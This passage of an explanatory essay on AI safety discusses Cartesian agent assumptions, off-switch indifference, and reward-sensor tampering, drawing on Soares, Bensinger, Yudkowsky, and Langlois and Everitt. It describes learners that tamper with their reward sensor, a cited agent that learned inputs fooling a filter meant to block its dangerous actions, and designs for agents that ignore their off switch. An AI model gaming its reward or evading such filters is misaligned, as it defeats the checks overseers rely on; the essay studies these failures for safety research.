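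They also prove a result that bears more directly on the Cartesian assumption. The patch of cells is equivalent to an ordinary agent in a partly observable environment if the world can affect the agent's internal state only through the agent's inputs. Emmy is then in the same position as Alexei, with a screen and a controller. Anything that rewrites the agent's cells directly, such as an anvil, violates this condition. Putting the agent inside the world is therefore not enough to remove the assumption.

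The rest of the problem depends on what the agent can observe. With the lights off in C and D, Q-learning chose Shortcut no matter how much data it had, because it could not tell the rooms apart. A learner in a very large world usually cannot tell its situations apart either.

### Goals about the world

People usually want a machine to change something in the world, while a reinforcement learner tries to increase a number it receives. Soares imagines an agent whose reward depends on how many smiling faces its camera sees. A capable agent could put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera and make sure nobody moves it. Soares also cites a real case from 2002, in which an evolutionary search had to design an oscillating circuit. It produced one that used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers.

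Suppose we add a third action in room C, Tamper, which shows the robot's reward sensor a picture of finished work and earns 12. Detour is then worth 10.8 to a robot that tampers and 9 to one that works. Q-learning, both versions of Sarsa and the evolution strategy will all learn to tamper. They differ in how they estimate future reward, which doesn't help when the reward itself is wrong.

Better beliefs would not solve the problem Soares calls *ontology identification* either, because it remains even when an agent's model of the world is perfect. Soares gives the example of building an agent that maximizes the amount of diamond in the world. We could define diamond as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, but the designer would still have to find those atoms in whatever model of physics the agent learned. If the agent discovered that its world runs on quantum mechanics, its model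 might contain nothing that corresponds exactly to the atoms in the definition.

The problem is also partly separate from the Cartesian assumption. Bensinger points to Alex Mennen's variant of AIXI, which has preferences about its environment instead of its percepts. But Bensinger worries that a deeply dualistic agent of this sort would misunderstand its own camera. It might edit the camera to show paperclips and believe it had created real ones.

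### Blindness by design

Langlois and Everitt end their paper by suggesting that designers may want to keep a hidden assumption that makes an agent ignore its off switch. Efficient learning algorithms make assumptions about the world, and designers can use these to prevent an agent from taking certain facts into account, which makes it easier to control. As an example of what can go wrong without such an assumption, they cite an experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned filter blocking its dangerous actions.

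*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) pursues the same goal by changing the rewards. One of its aims is "effective disbelief", in which an agent behaves as if a particular event could never happen. This is more selective than Q-learning, which disregards every override.

A commenter on *Bridge Collapse* proposed using Cartesian blindness as a safety fuse. An ambitious program looking for computing power might overwrite the nearest computer without realizing that it was running on it, and so destroy itself. Bensinger agreed that designers will have to take shortcuts at first, provided the system is safe in the meantime and can fix them later, but doubted that this was the right one. He argued that a Cartesian agent won't care about preserving itself, but that it will be just as hard to give it any other temporary goal that isn't about its own percepts. He also doubted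 that anyone understood the mistakes of such agents well enough to stay ahead of them. By the time someone had worked out the necessary patches, others might have built a naturalized agent from scratch.

Yudkowsky replied that an agent needs a model of how it works to improve itself reliably, and a Cartesian design leaves this out. He considered Hutter's approach much closer to a sound design than programs that modify themselves haphazardly, because nobody can say which of their properties will last after such changes.

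Bensinger also expected Cartesian designs to be too limited ever to become general intelligences, and feared that they would distract careful researchers while a messier approach succeeded. The second prediction has held up well. Approximations of AIXI still play small games, while the capable systems have come from training large networks without a theory of naturalized induction.

The two sides mostly discuss different agents. In the off-switch world, Langlois and Everitt know the one override that can occur and can calculate how each learner will respond. Bensinger and Yudkowsky consider an agent that will face changes nobody has listed, including some it makes itself. Deliberately designing an agent to ignore changes to itself is reasonable in the first situation, but becomes harder to defend as the list of possible changes gets less complete. For example, a robot that leaves the button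 alone because it ignores overrides will also ignore a failing arm when it moves to a new building.
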